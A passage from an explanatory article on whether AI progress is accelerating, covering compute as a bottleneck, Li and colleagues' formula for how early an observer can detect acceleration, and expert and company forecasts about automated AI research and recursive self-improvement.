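Economists can estimate which case is closest from how firms react to prices. If computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers, and firms respond by buying far more of it and hiring fewer people, each can largely replace the other. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried this with data on AI developers. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, the computing power, or both.

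An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is scarce. In August 2026 the company tightened security on work with Astra, its most capable model, after early signs that it might be dangerous in cyberattacks. Over the following week, the computing power used for training work on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of that fall by using more on other models, so they evidently had other uses waiting. These figures do not measure how much progress was lost, since the other projects may have been less valuable.

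Computing power also limits the value of better algorithms. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the first stage of training became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some of the best new algorithms help only at a large scale. In the extreme case, an automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would keep inventing better algorithms but soon be unable to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected ever more chips, and that they might look for other kinds if the supply stopped growing.

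In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents ran out of good ideas long before they had spent their budgets. Computing power may become the main bottleneck only once AI systems choose better experiments.

### How early could an observer tell?

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a formula for telling acceleration from steady exponential growth, which shows how much warning an observer could expect. It applies to improvements that come after random waits and each multiply the capability of AI by the same factor. The average wait stays the same under steady growth but gets shorter with each improvement under acceleration. The observer must decide which is happening, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

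The number of improvements the observer must see is approximately

n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next, so an ℓ of 0.04 means about 4 per cent faster each time. The tenth wait differs from the first by about ten times as much as the second does, so later waits are far more informative, and the total evidence after n waits grows roughly with ℓ² × n³. The formula follows because the observer can decide once that total reaches a certain level.

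Dividing progress into smaller steps therefore helps the observer. If each step is an eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many steps to decide, so AI has gone through only half as many doublings by then. The table gives exact results for an example in which AI capability initially doubles about every 4.5 months and growth heads toward a finite-time singularity.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Total gain by then | Average time to decision | Average time left |
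|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 months | About 8 days |

Developers see each small improvement that goes into their models, so they can recognise acceleration while most of the time before a discontinuity is still left. Outsiders see only a few new models a year, each combining many of these improvements, and would probably not recognise acceleration until shortly before the discontinuity. This is a strong practical reason for developers to publish their measurements regularly.

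The observer in the model knows the starting pace and how strong any acceleration would be, and starts watching when it begins. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest, but do not prove, that an observer who doesn't know the starting pace needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. For improvements of 10 per cent each, that means about 48, by which time AI would be almost a hundred times as capable. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number is always enough, because a very weak acceleration is almost identical to steady growth.

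Improvements are also hard to count. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, which formed 372 groups of related results. A day later the collection was down to 719 manuscripts because of a sign error. Someone counting new ideas would have to decide whether to count manuscripts or groups, and whether to include unchecked results.

The date is hard to forecast even in the model. If each improvement doubles capability and every parameter is known, a precaution that takes twelve months to prepare has a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time only if work starts while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the illustration the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95 per cent chance, and there is a 14 per cent chance that the singularity comes within those twelve months.

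Uncertainty about the strength of the feedback, by contrast, makes very long waits more likely. Using one plausible range of strengths, Li and colleagues get a 74 per cent chance that the feedback is strong enough for a singularity. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 7 per cent chance of waiting more than ten years. They offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts of AI development, and leave out the generation time that Ord emphasises.

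### What experts expect

Where measurements are lacking, people have to rely on judgement. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Effective computing power combines the quantity of chips with the efficiency of algorithms. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Both groups answered before most of the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported, so their estimates might well be higher today.

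People inside the companies expect AI to do more of the work of building AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic has also described three possible futures, which The Decoder summarises. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps for lack of energy or chips. In the second, AI does more and more of the work while people control its direction, and Anthropic believes it is on this path. The third is full recursive self-improvement. The company considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, but progress could look just as steady shortly before a chip shortage took effect.

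Insiders know their own systems best, but they have a commercial interest in high expectations. Their forecasts are about who does the research, so they are not directly comparable with METR's study, which was about the rate of progress. A system could build its successor without human help and still take as long as people would have.
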